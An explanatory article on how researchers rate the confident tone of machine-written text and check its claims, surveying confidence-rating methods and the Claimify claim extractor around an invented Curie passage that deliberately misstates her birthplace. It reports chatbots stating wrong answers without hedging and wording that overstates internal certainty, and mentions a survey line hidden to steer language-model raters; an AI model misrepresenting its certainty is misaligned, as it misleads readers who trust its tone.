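# Authoritative tone and factual accuracy in machine-written text: how to measure the one and check the other

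## Sounding sure, being sure and being right

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and then writes new text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and draft reports. Much of their output is fluent and shows no doubt, like an encyclopedia entry, but some of it is false. Researchers have responded with two kinds of measurement. One rates how confident a text sounds, and the other checks its factual claims against evidence. Neither can replace the other, because a false sentence can have exactly the same tone as a true one.

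The following passage is invented, and serves as the worked example throughout:

> Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She was undoubtedly the first woman to become a professor at the University of Paris. She probably died of an illness caused by radiation. Her life remains the most inspiring in science.

The passage contains one factual error. Curie was born in Warsaw, according to the Nobel Prize website's question-and-answer page *Marie Curie* (2008), which also confirms the year of birth and both prizes. The professorship has two possible dates. Curie took over her late husband's teaching post on 5 November 1906 and became titular professor on 16 November 1908, according to *Trials, tribulations and consecration (1906-1919)*, a history page from PSL, a Paris university. The Franklin Institute's *Marie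 Curie* dates her appointment to the vacant chair to 1906. She was the first woman by either date, and the sentence in the passage gives no year, so it is correct. A separate article on the Nobel site, also titled *Marie Curie*, gives radiation exposure as the "likely" cause of her fatal aplastic anaemia, a blood disease. The passage's last sentence is a judgement that no document could settle.

So the false statement is made confidently, while the statement about her death, which sounds least sure, is correct. A reader who used tone to decide what to double-check would pick the statement about her death instead of the false one.

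### Three quantities

A claim here is a single statement of fact that evidence could show to be true or false. Three things about a claim are easy to confuse.

Expressed confidence, also called linguistic assertiveness or decisiveness, is how sure the text sounds to a reader, judged from its wording alone and usually scored from 0 to 1. Internal confidence is an estimate of how sure the model itself is, based on either the probability it assigned to its answer or how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question many times. An answer is true if it matches the facts, regardless of what the model computed or how it phrased the result.

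Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* that readers can't see a chatbot's internal confidence, so they judge its reliability from its language. They may trust it too much when its wording is more certain than its internal confidence, and doubt good information when its wording is less certain.

If someone asked the model behind the Kraków sentence for Curie's birthplace twenty times, it might answer Kraków nineteen times. Its internal confidence would then be high, and it would be wrong. It might instead answer Kraków eight times, Warsaw seven times and Łódź five times. Its internal confidence would then be low, yet the sentence in the passage could be the same, word for word. The two cases call for different remedies. When the answers are split, a hedge gives the reader an accurate warning. When nineteen of the twenty agree,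 a hedge would misreport the model's state, and only better knowledge could prevent the mistake or an outside check catch it.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) base their argument on the difference between being factual and expressing uncertainty faithfully. A model's output is factual if it matches the external world, and it expresses uncertainty faithfully if it matches the model's internal state. They argue that the second goal is more tractable. They call errors made with high internal confidence "honest mistakes". The label is generous, but such errors do occur, and they would persist even if a model always expressed its uncertainty faithfully.

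Ghafouri and colleagues compared wording with internal confidence by having OpenAI's GPT-4 judge political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already labelled. The explanations read as assertive even where internal certainty was low, and people's ratings of assertiveness tracked internal certainty only weakly. A larger and more recent study, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), asked 30 openly available models to answer questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, it compared each rating with the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Averages over whole tasks and models correlated much better, at 0.48, but they are little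 help in deciding whether to believe a particular answer. The study measured numerical self-ratings rather than tone, so it is only indirect evidence about the wording of ordinary prose.

A model can also be internally confident and wrong. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on trivia questions. It selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly when asked directly, then put them in other prompt settings that drew out wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high internal certainty. Larger models may do better, but the problem is not limited to this experiment. Yona and colleagues survey published attempts to separate right answers from wrong ones by internal confidence, and find typical scores of 0.70 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores mean that if one right and one wrong answer are drawn at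 random, the right one has the higher confidence about 70 to 85% of the time.

A model can also give a true answer with low confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 60% confidence in each, about sixty will be right, and discarding every doubtful answer would discard those sixty too.

A chatbot can word an answer confidently and still be wrong. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time in this test, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Most of the wrong answers must therefore have been stated without hedging. ChatGPT has changed since, and citing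 news articles was a hard test for it, so these figures are a poor guide to its error rate today.

Hedged answers can also be correct. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave four-option exam questions to nine models from 2023, mostly with instructions to signal certainty or to reason aloud. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time, while guessing would score 25%. Sure-sounding answers were therefore more likely to be right, but nearly half of them were wrong.

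### The words that carry confidence

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is. A hedge, which some papers call a weakener, lowers expressed confidence, such as "probably", "it may be that" or "I think". A strengthener raises it, such as "undoubtedly" or "I am certain that". A claim with no marker is a plain statement. In the Curie passage, the third sentence has a strengthener, the fourth has a hedge, and the claims about her birth and her prizes are plain statements.

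Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, draw on linguistics to classify these expressions more finely, and some of the distinctions matter for checking. "Curie was born around 1867" and "I think Curie was born in 1867" are both hedged, but "around" changes the claim itself, which would still be true if the year were slightly off, while "I think" weakens only the speaker's commitment to the claim. Among the strengtheners, verbs such as "know" and "realise" can mislead because they presuppose that what follows is true. "Few people realise that Curie was born in Kraków" appears to be about what people realise, but it takes the false birthplace for granted.

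Markers of source, such as "according to the Nobel Prize website", "studies show" and "I heard that", are harder to place on a scale because they can raise or lower confidence depending on the source. A named reference work adds authority, while hearsay reduces it. "Studies show" suggests the authority of research without naming a study that a reader could look up. These phrases also add a second claim, about the source itself. "According to the Nobel Prize website, Curie was born in Kraków" would be wrong about both Curie's birthplace and the website's content.

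None of these words stands for a fixed probability. Ulmer and colleagues report from earlier experiments that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. People also choose markers for reasons unrelated to how sure they are, such as hedging to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, or using stronger markers to persuade. Someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" often has no doubt about it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models used the same marker at substantially different levels of internal confidence from one set of questions to another, so a model's "probably" may reflect a different level of confidence on an easy quiz than on a hard one.

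Hedging every claim doesn't help either. If every claim in the Curie passage began with "probably", the Kraków error would be no easier to spot. Yona and colleagues point out that uniform hedging can match a model's overall error rate without helping the reader judge any single answer.

Readers treat a plain statement as a confident one, not as a midpoint between "undoubtedly" and "probably". In a second part of their 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants in the United States the openings of a chatbot's answers to hard questions about capital cities. The answers themselves were missing, so participants had to decide from the phrasing alone whether to rely on the chatbot or look the answer up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after a strengthener such as "I'm certain it's", and just as often after a plain opening such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose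 to look the answer up about 90% of the time. This part of the study was small, covered one kind of trivia and put little at stake for participants, but the gap between plain and hedged openings was very large.

A likely explanation comes from ordinary conversation. Ulmer and colleagues describe a norm, going back to the philosopher Paul Grice, that cooperative speakers try to be truthful and informative, which includes admitting when they are unsure. A listener who hears no such admission reasonably concludes that the speaker is sure. This inference works fairly well with a careful human expert, but it fails with a program that omits hedges by default. That default comes partly from training, which rewards confident guessing. When Zhou and colleagues asked their exam questions with no special instruction, only 5% of the answers contained any epistemic marker, so a reader could learn almost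 nothing from the absence of a hedge.

Models also use plain wording when certainty is justified. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), for example, Qwen3-4B answered correctly on all 150 prompts where only one conclusion was possible, using plain assertions and never "must" or "should". Methods for rating tone therefore tend to treat a plain assertion as confident. The scoring instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), for instance, call for a score near 100 out of 100 for a sentence without hedging. Counting words like "undoubtedly" would miss most of the confidence in machine-written prose, and would miss the error in the Curie passage.

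### Supported is not the same as true

Checking a claim means comparing it with evidence, often because nobody can now observe the past event it describes, such as a birth in 1867. The verdict is "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". It describes how the claim relates to the evidence, so it is only as reliable as that evidence, which can be flawed in several ways.

A reference source can be wrong. A biographical page archived at MITH, a digital humanities institute at the University of Maryland, gives leukaemia as the cause of Marie Curie's death, while the Nobel site gives aplastic anaemia. A checker would mark "Curie died of leukaemia" as supported if it found only the Maryland page, and as refuted if it found only the Nobel page. Good sources also disagree on smaller details. The Nobel site's facts page, *Marie Curie*, lists Sallanches as the place where she died, while other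 reference works place the sanatorium in nearby Passy.

A published statement can be out of date. On the Nobel question-and-answer page, which first appeared in January 2008, Curie is described as the only woman "so far" to have won the prize twice. The announcements in any October could make that sentence false while the page stayed the same.

Evidence can also be missing. The same page does not mention a professorship in Paris, so a checker with no other source should return "not enough evidence" for the third sentence of the passage, even though that sentence is true.

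The Nobel article supports the fourth sentence partly because the sentence includes the hedge "probably", which matches the article's "likely". Without the hedge, the sentence would make a stronger claim than the article does, though it might still be true.

The same caution applies to the research figures above. Simhi and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the one stored in the dataset as an error, and Ghafouri and colleagues counted a political statement as true if PolitiFact had labelled it true. "Accuracy" in this literature nearly always means agreement with a reference. The difference between agreement and truth hardly matters for Curie's birthplace, since the biographies agree on Warsaw, but it matters a good deal for claims that are contested, recent or rarely written about.

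Rating the tone of a text and checking its facts involves these steps:

1. Rate how confident each sentence sounds.
2. Extract the claims that evidence could settle.
3. Find evidence for each claim and reach a verdict.
4. Check the citations and quotations.
5. Keep the tone of the text from swaying whoever, or whatever, does the checking.
6. Turn the verdicts into a score and estimate its error.
7. Compare tone with truth, claim by claim.
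8. Correct the wording where the two disagree.

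## Rating how confident a text sounds

Researchers score how confident a sentence or longer passage sounds using a word list, a classifier trained on texts that people have rated, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades text according to written instructions. These methods differ most in how they score plain statements. Machine-written prose consists largely of plain statements, so this difference affects most of the scores.

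### Word lists

A word list assigns values to epistemic markers. A program searches the text for the listed words and adds up their values. In the simplest version, a strengthener counts +1, a hedge −1 and everything else 0. The method takes almost no computing power, gives the same text the same score every time, and lets anyone see which words produced the score.

The weakness of rating confidence against a reference list is that the list may cover few phrases. One list, which Karle Flanagan and Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider published in 2019, has probability judgements from more than 120 people for just 18 phrases, such as "almost certain" and "about even". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, object that so short a list cannot represent the way people hedge in conversation. They point to nine kinds of hedge in a guide to academic writing,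 including verbs such as "appear", nouns such as "assumption" and openings such as "it can be argued that".

A longer list catches more hedges, but it also flags more words that aren't hedges. The same guide lists "often" as a hedge, yet a biographer who writes "Curie often worked late" may be completely sure of it. Neighbouring words can also change a word's effect, as "doubt" lowers confidence in "I doubt it" but raises it in "no doubt". A program that ignores capital letters will mistake the month in "May 1906" for a hedge.

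A statistical model can learn how much weight to give each word. Ghafouri and colleagues included such a model in their comparison of raters. It is a random forest, which combines the results of many small decision trees, and it uses individual words from a 2022 taxonomy by Vasyl Byalyk and Liudmyla Nizhnik. But weighting doesn't help with a sentence that contains no listed word, so the designer has to pick a default score for it. A default of 0 is too low, since readers take plain statements as confident, but a high default gives almost every sentence in a typical chatbot answer the same score.

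### Classifiers trained on human ratings

A classifier learns from hundreds or thousands of texts that people have rated for confidence. A training program adjusts a language model until its scores come close to the human ratings. Because the model processes the whole sentence, it can learn that "no doubt" signals confidence while "doubt" signals uncertainty. It can also learn that a sentence without markers sounds confident, if the raters judged such sentences that way.

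Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens built a model in 2021 to measure certainty in science communication. It uses SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. Ghafouri and colleagues treated it as the state of the art but noted that it accepts only short inputs and was trained only on news and scientific articles.

Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to rate how confident short answers to factual questions sound. They had four commercial models answer 200 trivia questions at five levels of confidence, from firm statement down to refusal, and sampled 10,000 answers. For each answer, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored how confident it sounded from 0 to 100. After heavy filtering, 1,622 answers remained as a test set. The classifier is a small language model called DistilRoBERTa with a scoring layer on top, trained on rated answers outside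 that set.

The classifier's mean squared error, the average squared gap between its scores and the human averages, was about 51. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5's typical error was 13.5 points with a one-sentence rating prompt and almost 17 with a longer one. The classifier finished the job in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes and cost 53 cents with the short prompt and $3.12 with the long one.

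The comparison with GPT-5 favours the classifier, though, because the classifier's training answers came from the same kinds of question and the same pool of raters as the test answers. Also, only 64 of the 1,622 test answers came from the high-confidence level, where most of the plain statements are, so a model could do well on this test and still be bad at rating plain statements, the most common kind of sentence.

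### Judge models and their instructions

A judge model can work from a prompt alone, without rated examples. The prompt therefore has to state the decisions that a classifier would learn from its raters, and anyone can inspect them there. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, which describes a method for rewording answers to match their reliability, includes a prompt with several such decisions.

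The judge receives one sentence and rates how confident it sounds from 0 to 100, with no explanation. The rating must depend only on tone and wording, not accuracy, so "Marie Curie was born in Kraków" and "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" should score the same. Unhedged sentences, strong certainty and short, decisive answers all score towards 100. For example, the one-word answer "Kraków" to the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" should score near the top.

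Other prompts implement the same decision through examples. One in the appendix of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper uses a scale from 0 to 5. It scores an unhedged statement about children's exercise 5, a finding that screening "appeared to reduce" deaths 4, and a statement that organisations "may benefit" from something 3.

Human raters seem to place plain statements a little below full confidence. In the sample ratings that Tao and colleagues print, a plain statement about where two people first met scored between 70 and 85, averaging about 78. A sentence beginning "I'm positive that" averaged 90. Two sentences are weak evidence, but they suggest a gap between plain and strengthened wording, which is lost if a prompt assigns both a score of 100.

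Refusals are harder to rate. Under the calibration prompt, an answer that firmly points out a lack of information scores towards 100, while other abstentions and random guesses score towards 0. "There is not enough information to determine her birthplace" would therefore score near 100, and "Sorry, I don't know" near 0. An older prompt, which Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva published in 2024, gives every refusal the maximum score, presumably because an answer that asserts nothing has nothing to hedge. The Mechanical Turk workers were instructed to give refusals 0.

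Each rule is defensible, but mixing them distorts results. With the older, longer prompt, GPT-5 missed by almost 17 points, a mean squared error of 278. The test set contained 11 answers from the refusal level. If GPT-5 scored them all at 100 and the workers scored them at 0, those answers alone would account for about 68 of the 278. It is cleaner to label refusals separately and keep them off the confidence scale. Ghafouri and colleagues did something similar when they had GPT-4 sort explanations by whether they asserted that a statement was true, that it was false, or neither. In a sample of about a hundred, its labels matched human ones 86.7% of the time.

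The older prompt instead asks the judge to extract each assertion in the answer and estimate, from the wording alone, how likely it is to be true. In the worked examples, "I think" gets a score of 0.8, and an answer that names two possible television episodes gets 0.5 for each. Scoring individual claims is an advantage over scoring whole answers, but a judge asked to estimate the likelihood of truth may be more likely to use its own knowledge.

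The calibration prompt includes a list of markers with the average ratings people gave them, to bring the judges closer to human perception. Three small models then score each sentence three times. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with human ratings. This measure compares how two sets of scores rank the same texts, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. But the reference list and the human ratings in the test both came from Tao and colleagues, so 0.85 probably overstates how well the judges would do on unfamiliar text.

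### The Curie passage scored two ways

The scores below come from applying the rules by hand, so they illustrate the methods and are not any model's output. The word list is the simple +1, 0, −1 version, and the judge scores follow the calibration prompt.

| Sentence | Status | Word list | Judge prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Kraków in 1867 | False | 0 | 95 |
| Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911 | Correct | 0 | 95 |
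| "Undoubtedly" the first woman professor | Correct | +1 | 100 |
| "Probably" died of an illness caused by radiation | Correct | −1 | 70 |
| Most inspiring life in science | Opinion | 0 | 95 |

The word list flags the statements about the professorship and the cause of death, both of which are correct. The false statement about the birthplace scores 0, as does the sentence about the prizes.

Both of those sentences score 95 on the judge prompt, which fairly reflects how confident they sound. The last sentence also scores 95, although it is an opinion, so anyone comparing tone with truth has to remove opinions first.

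### Raters compared on five kinds of text

The *Epistemic Integrity* study by Ghafouri and colleagues had people rate longer and more varied writing. The team drew 800 texts equally from five sources: persuasive arguments by people and language models, reader comments from the Globe and Mail newspaper, posts from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's views, arguments Llama 3 8B wrote about political statements, and the science texts used for Pei and Jurgens's model. Fourteen coders, three of them experts, scored each text from 0 to 10 for assertiveness, meaning how strongly and confidently it presents its arguments.

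The first version of the comparison, from November 2024, covered seven raters. The best was a copy of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on their own examples, using human scores rounded to one decimal place. Its error was less than half that of the earlier methods. For that test, the team split the texts at random, so the model had been trained on writing from every source. In a harder test, the team trained each rater on four sources and measured its error on the fifth. They added two larger Llama models to the comparison in March 2025.

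| Rater | Average error on the held-out source | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.82 (newspaper comments) | 0.92 (Llama arguments) |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on rounded scores | 1.08 | 0.94 (Reddit) | 1.42 (Llama arguments) |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 1.16 | 0.99 (newspaper comments) | 1.36 (Llama arguments) |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 1.26 | 0.75 (Reddit) | 1.90 (Llama arguments) |
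| Pei and Jurgens's model, as published | 1.71 | 0.83 (science) | 2.31 (Reddit) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 1.75 | 1.33 (Reddit) | 2.15 (Llama arguments) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 1.98 | 1.79 (Reddit) | 2.14 (science) |
| Pei and Jurgens's model, fine-tuned further | 2.35 | 1.29 (Llama arguments) | 4.26 (Reddit) |

Whether an error of about 1 is good depends on how the team standardised it, and the paper gives no formula. It describes the measure only as a standardised mean squared error that normalises outputs across models, which could mean at least three things.

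- The team may have divided the human scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. A rater that gave every text the average score would then have an error of 1. GPT-4o at 1.08 would be slightly worse than that, and Llama at 0.87 slightly better.
- They may have standardised the raters' scores as well as the human ones. Unrelated scores would then produce an error of 2, and an error of 1 would mean a correlation of 0.5. But if they did this within each held-out source, no error could exceed 4, and the table contains a 4.26.
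- The figures may be squared points on the original scale, despite the name. An error of 1 would then be a typical miss of one point out of ten, which would be a respectable result.

The table therefore supports a ranking of the raters but cannot show how good the best of them is.

A survey in the same study is more informative, because correlations do not depend on the scale. The team recruited 467 people to represent a cross-section of the United States population. Each person rated four explanations that GPT had given for calling a political statement true or false, for a total of 1,868 ratings. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of every original explanation: a more assertive one in the voice of a confident chief executive, and a less assertive one in the voice of someone unfamiliar with the topic.

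The fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.593 with people's ratings. The paper's text instead gives the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, as 0.55. The figures here are the Spearman values from the paper's main correlation table.

Much of that 0.593 comes from telling the three versions apart. The correlation was 0.400 among the original explanations, 0.372 among the assertive versions and 0.048 among the hesitant versions, so the model was no use for deciding which of two hesitant texts sounded more hesitant. The hesitant texts may all have been so heavily hedged that there was little to rank. Even so, a good overall correlation does not guarantee that a model can distinguish a light hedge from a heavy one.

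Individual scores can also be badly wrong. The appendix includes an explanation of Donald Trump's 2016 remarks about negotiating down the national debt. It opens by stating that he "did indeed" make the suggestion and ends with "the fact remains", but its assertiveness score is 0.0, which is either a misprint or a complete failure by the rater.

### Tone and the model's own certainty

Ghafouri and colleagues found a weak link between assertive wording and internal certainty. To measure certainty, they had GPT-4 score how certain it was of its own verdicts, then adjusted the scores to fit actual outcomes on a separate set of statements. The adjusted scores correlated at 0.3 with the assertiveness of the explanations. In the survey, the correlation fell to 0.054 with the rater's scores and 0.145 with people's own.

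The survey figures exaggerate the mismatch because they include explanations that GPT-4o rewrote to sound bolder or more timid. The rewriting changed the tone but not the certainty score, which weakens the correlation by design. For the original explanations alone, the certainty score had a correlation of 0.140 with the rater's scores and 0.194 with people's, but with so few texts, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

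A more serious doubt is that the appendix describes the certainty score as the predicted probability that a statement is true. If the correlations were calculated from that number unchanged, a confident verdict of "false" from GPT-4 would count as very low certainty. Even a model whose tone matched its certainty perfectly would then show a weak correlation. The general finding that assertive wording is a poor guide to internal certainty may well be right, but these correlations are not a reliable measure of how poor a guide it is.

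Tao and colleagues also used their classifier to test how well the tone of a model's answers separates right answers from wrong ones. They asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 to answer SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The models scored between 0.47 and 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and GPT-5 scored 0.50. When the prompt also told the models to hedge if they were uncertain, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5 rose only to 0.53. The researchers counted refusals as zero confidence, so any good score partly reflects knowing when to decline.

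### How far people agree

All of these tests treat the average human rating as the right answer, so it matters how closely people agree. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, the correlation between each coder's scores and the average ranged from 0.495 to 0.813, with a mean of 0.70. That is decent agreement, though the figure is somewhat too high if the average includes the coder's own score. Correlation also ignores differences in level, so a coder who always scored two points above the average would correlate perfectly with it while disagreeing about every text.

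Tao and colleagues published ratings that look much more consistent, but only because of how they cleaned them. They first identified workers who had followed the instruction to rate refusals 0. For each confidence level, they then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of those workers' mean. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. The filter removes careless answers, but it also removes answers from careful people who interpreted a phrase differently. Tao and colleagues accept that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably score 30 or 70.

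When readers' confidence ratings differ widely, the average is close to few of them, so the spread is worth reporting too. Agreement among human coders is also the right standard for judging a machine rater. If the machine matches the average rating about as well as a typical coder does, it is as useful as one more coder.

### Other fields and other languages

A model that rates confidence can be much less accurate outside the field it was trained on. Pei and Jurgens's model had an error of 0.83 on the science texts it had learned from, and between 1.56 and 2.31 on texts from four other sources. Further training on those four sources raised its error on the science texts to 2.08, so it did not become a good general rater.

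Part of the reason must be that fields use the same words differently. In a research paper, "the results suggest" is the standard way to report a finding the writer believes. In a chatbot's answer about a train timetable, the same phrase would sound like a warning that the answer may be wrong. Readers judge confidence against what is normal for the kind of text they are reading, and a rater trained in one field has learned that field's norms. The 11B Llama model's errors stayed between 0.82 and 0.92, which suggests that a larger model with varied training works better across fields. But in most of the five sources, people or models are arguing a case, so the result may not hold for encyclopedia entries or medical advice.

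The human ratings in these studies are of English text, so the methods are untested in other languages. A translated word list is unlikely to work, since some languages express doubt through grammar. French newspapers, for example, put unconfirmed reports in the conditional. "Marie Curie serait née à Cracovie" means that she was reportedly born in Kraków, and only the verb form expresses the doubt. A classifier or judge model could learn to recognise this, and comparing its scores with French readers' ratings would show whether it had.

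### Force and certainty

The coders were instructed to rate how strongly and confidently a text presents its arguments, but a text can have one quality without the other. An angry newspaper comment can be forceful without making a definite claim, while the values in a table of boiling points are stated confidently but without force.

Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, looked for these two components inside a model. They fine-tuned the 1B version of Llama 3.2 on 645 of the rated texts and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, at each of its 16 layers. They then ranked the texts by human score and searched for the cut-off at which the activations for high-scoring and low-scoring texts differed most. That cut-off put 25 texts in the high group and 620 in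 the low group, and the groups were most clearly separated in layers 5 and 6.

The 25 high-scoring texts formed two clusters on a two-dimensional map of their activations. Tsujimura and Tagade used summaries by ChatGPT to label one cluster emotional and the other logical. The labels follow a theory in psychology that separates persuasion by evidence from persuasion by feeling and other superficial cues. To test whether the clusters affected the ratings, they removed each cluster's activation pattern. Removing the emotional pattern made the model's predictions worse for most kinds of text, while removing the logical pattern made them worse mainly for the logical texts.

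Tsujimura and Tagade had expected assertiveness to have two components, certainty and persuasion. Instead, expressions of certainty partly overlapped with the logical cluster and had little influence on the predicted scores. If human raters judge text the same way, assertiveness scores depend more on emotional force than on how sure the writer sounds.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from 25 texts and one small model, and the labels are based on a chatbot's summaries. The model's average error on held-out sources was 1.94, close to the 1.98 near the bottom of the table above, so the clusters may reflect the mistakes of a weak rater more than assertiveness itself. But the instructions are ambiguous, and this is easy to fix by asking raters separately how sure the writer sounds that the claim is true and how forceful the writing is.

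### A procedure for rating tone

1. **Choose the unit.** Rate single claims where possible. The five judge scores for the Curie passage average 91, which hides its only hedge, and even a single sentence can mix tones. In the sentence about Curie's death, "probably" applies to the cause and leaves the death itself in no doubt.

2. **Write down the rules.** Decide how to score plain statements and refusals, and what to do with opinions, before anyone rates anything. Human raters and judge models need the same rules, or their disagreements will be about the rules.

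3. **Collect human ratings from the target field.** Use texts of the kind, length and language that the rater will face, with plenty of plain statements among them. Have several people rate each text, and tell them to ignore whether it is true. Include attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues hid a line in one explanation that told people to choose 6 and language models to choose 1, which catches inattentive workers as well as those who let a chatbot do the job. Exclude people who fail the checks, but keep unusual ratings from people who pass.

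4. **Test the rater on ratings it has not seen.** Compare its error with that of a rule that gives every text the average score. Look at plain and hedged texts separately, because a good overall correlation can conceal a failure on one of them. With a judge model, also change a fact and leave the tone alone. If the score moves when Warsaw replaces Kraków, the judge is using what it knows about Curie.

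5. **Report the agreement.** Give the correlation with the human average and the typical miss in points on the original scale, next to the same two figures for one human rater against the others. Name the model version, print the prompt, and repeat the test whenever either of them changes.

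## Extracting the claims that can be checked

A paragraph can be partly true, so a single verdict on it does little to locate the mistakes. Fact-checking systems therefore break a text into claims and check each one. They select the sentences with checkable content, resolve ambiguities where they can, and set aside the sentences that remain ambiguous. They then split the rest into claims and word each claim so that someone can check it without the surrounding text.

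Extraction errors carry through to the verdicts. If the extractor skips a false sentence, nobody checks it. The extractor can also correct a mistake by accident. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes how a language model could rewrite a false statement as a correct date of birth, so that the text is scored as correct where it was wrong. A model that has learned Curie's real birthplace could do the same to the Kraków sentence by extracting "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw".

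### Claimify, step by step

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, a claim extractor from Microsoft Research. It takes a question and a chatbot's answer, splits the answer into sentences, and runs each sentence, with some surrounding text, through up to three prompts.

In the selection stage, a language model decides whether the sentence contains a specific statement that evidence could settle. The statement need not be true or relevant to the question. The model discards advice, broad generalisations and sentences that only introduce a list. When a sentence mixes fact and opinion, the model keeps only the fact. In one example, it deletes "mind blowing" from a sentence about how fast a neutron star can spin, but keeps the figure of 600 rotations per second. It should discard the last sentence of the Curie passage,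 which is an opinion.

The disambiguation stage deals with words or phrases whose referent may be unclear, such as "she" or "last winter", and with sentences whose grammar allows more than one reading. "Marie and Pierre Curie taught in Paris and Warsaw" could mean that both taught in both cities or that each taught in one. The model resolves the ambiguity if readers who saw the question and the context would probably agree on the meaning, as they would for "she" in the Curie passage. Otherwise Claimify sets aside the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. It did this with a sentence that cited CNN and predicted what solar power could do "as early as 10 years from now". The context didn't give the current year, and the forecast could have been CNN's or the writer's.

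In the decomposition stage, the model splits the sentence into self-contained claims. It puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a fact-checker can see which words it added. It also has to keep attributions. If the text says that John highlights the importance of transparent communication, the fact-checker should check whether he does, not whether transparent communication is important.

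Setting ambiguous sentences aside avoids judging claims the writer never meant to make, but those sentences can still mislead a reader. Reporting their number is useful, as is having a person read them when the stakes are high.

### Three tests of an extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson judge extractors by three criteria. The source text should entail each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in the text and nothing else. Each claim should keep any context that could change its verdict.

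Claimify was compared with three extractors from 2024 on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. VeriScore, by Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer, extracts only verifiable claims. SAFE, by Jerry Wei and colleagues, and DnD, by Miriam Wanner and colleagues, have no instructions for handling sentences that contain no verifiable claims. All four extractors used GPT-4o, which also did the grading.

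| Extractor | Claims entailed by the text | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out | Claims that kept the needed context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

The entailment scores are high, but the grader is not accurate enough to tell the best ones apart. It disagreed with the researchers' labels on 5 of 80 claims, about 6%. Grader error is less likely to explain DnD's lower score.

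The extractors differ most in coverage. For this test, GPT-4o broke each sentence into separate details and labelled each one as checkable or not. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the two numbers are checkable and "iconic" is not. VeriScore almost never extracted an uncheckable detail, but it missed 44% of the checkable ones. SAFE and DnD extracted most of the checkable details, but also most of the opinions and generalities. Claimify did reasonably well at both including checkable details and leaving out uncheckable ones.

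People also find it hard to decide what is checkable. Three annotators labelled the 6,490 sentences in the answers. Their agreement in the first practice round was 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.72 in the main round, after they discussed their disagreements.

The context test checks whether adding context to a claim changes its verdict. Suppose John Smith defends government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, and an extractor produces the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might find him opposing healthcare regulation, and the checker would wrongly reject the claim. To detect such cases, GPT-4o rewrote each claim with as much context as the text provided. The researchers then searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the added context changed the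 verdict for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 13.0% of DnD's, with the other two extractors in between. Some of these changes probably come from the search engine, since slightly different queries can return different pages. Even so, missing context seems to be a problem for all four extractors, and Claimify's advantage is small.

Claimify's own creators ran these tests, on answers from one chatbot, so its lead may not hold for other kinds of text.

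### Splitting everything, or only what can be checked

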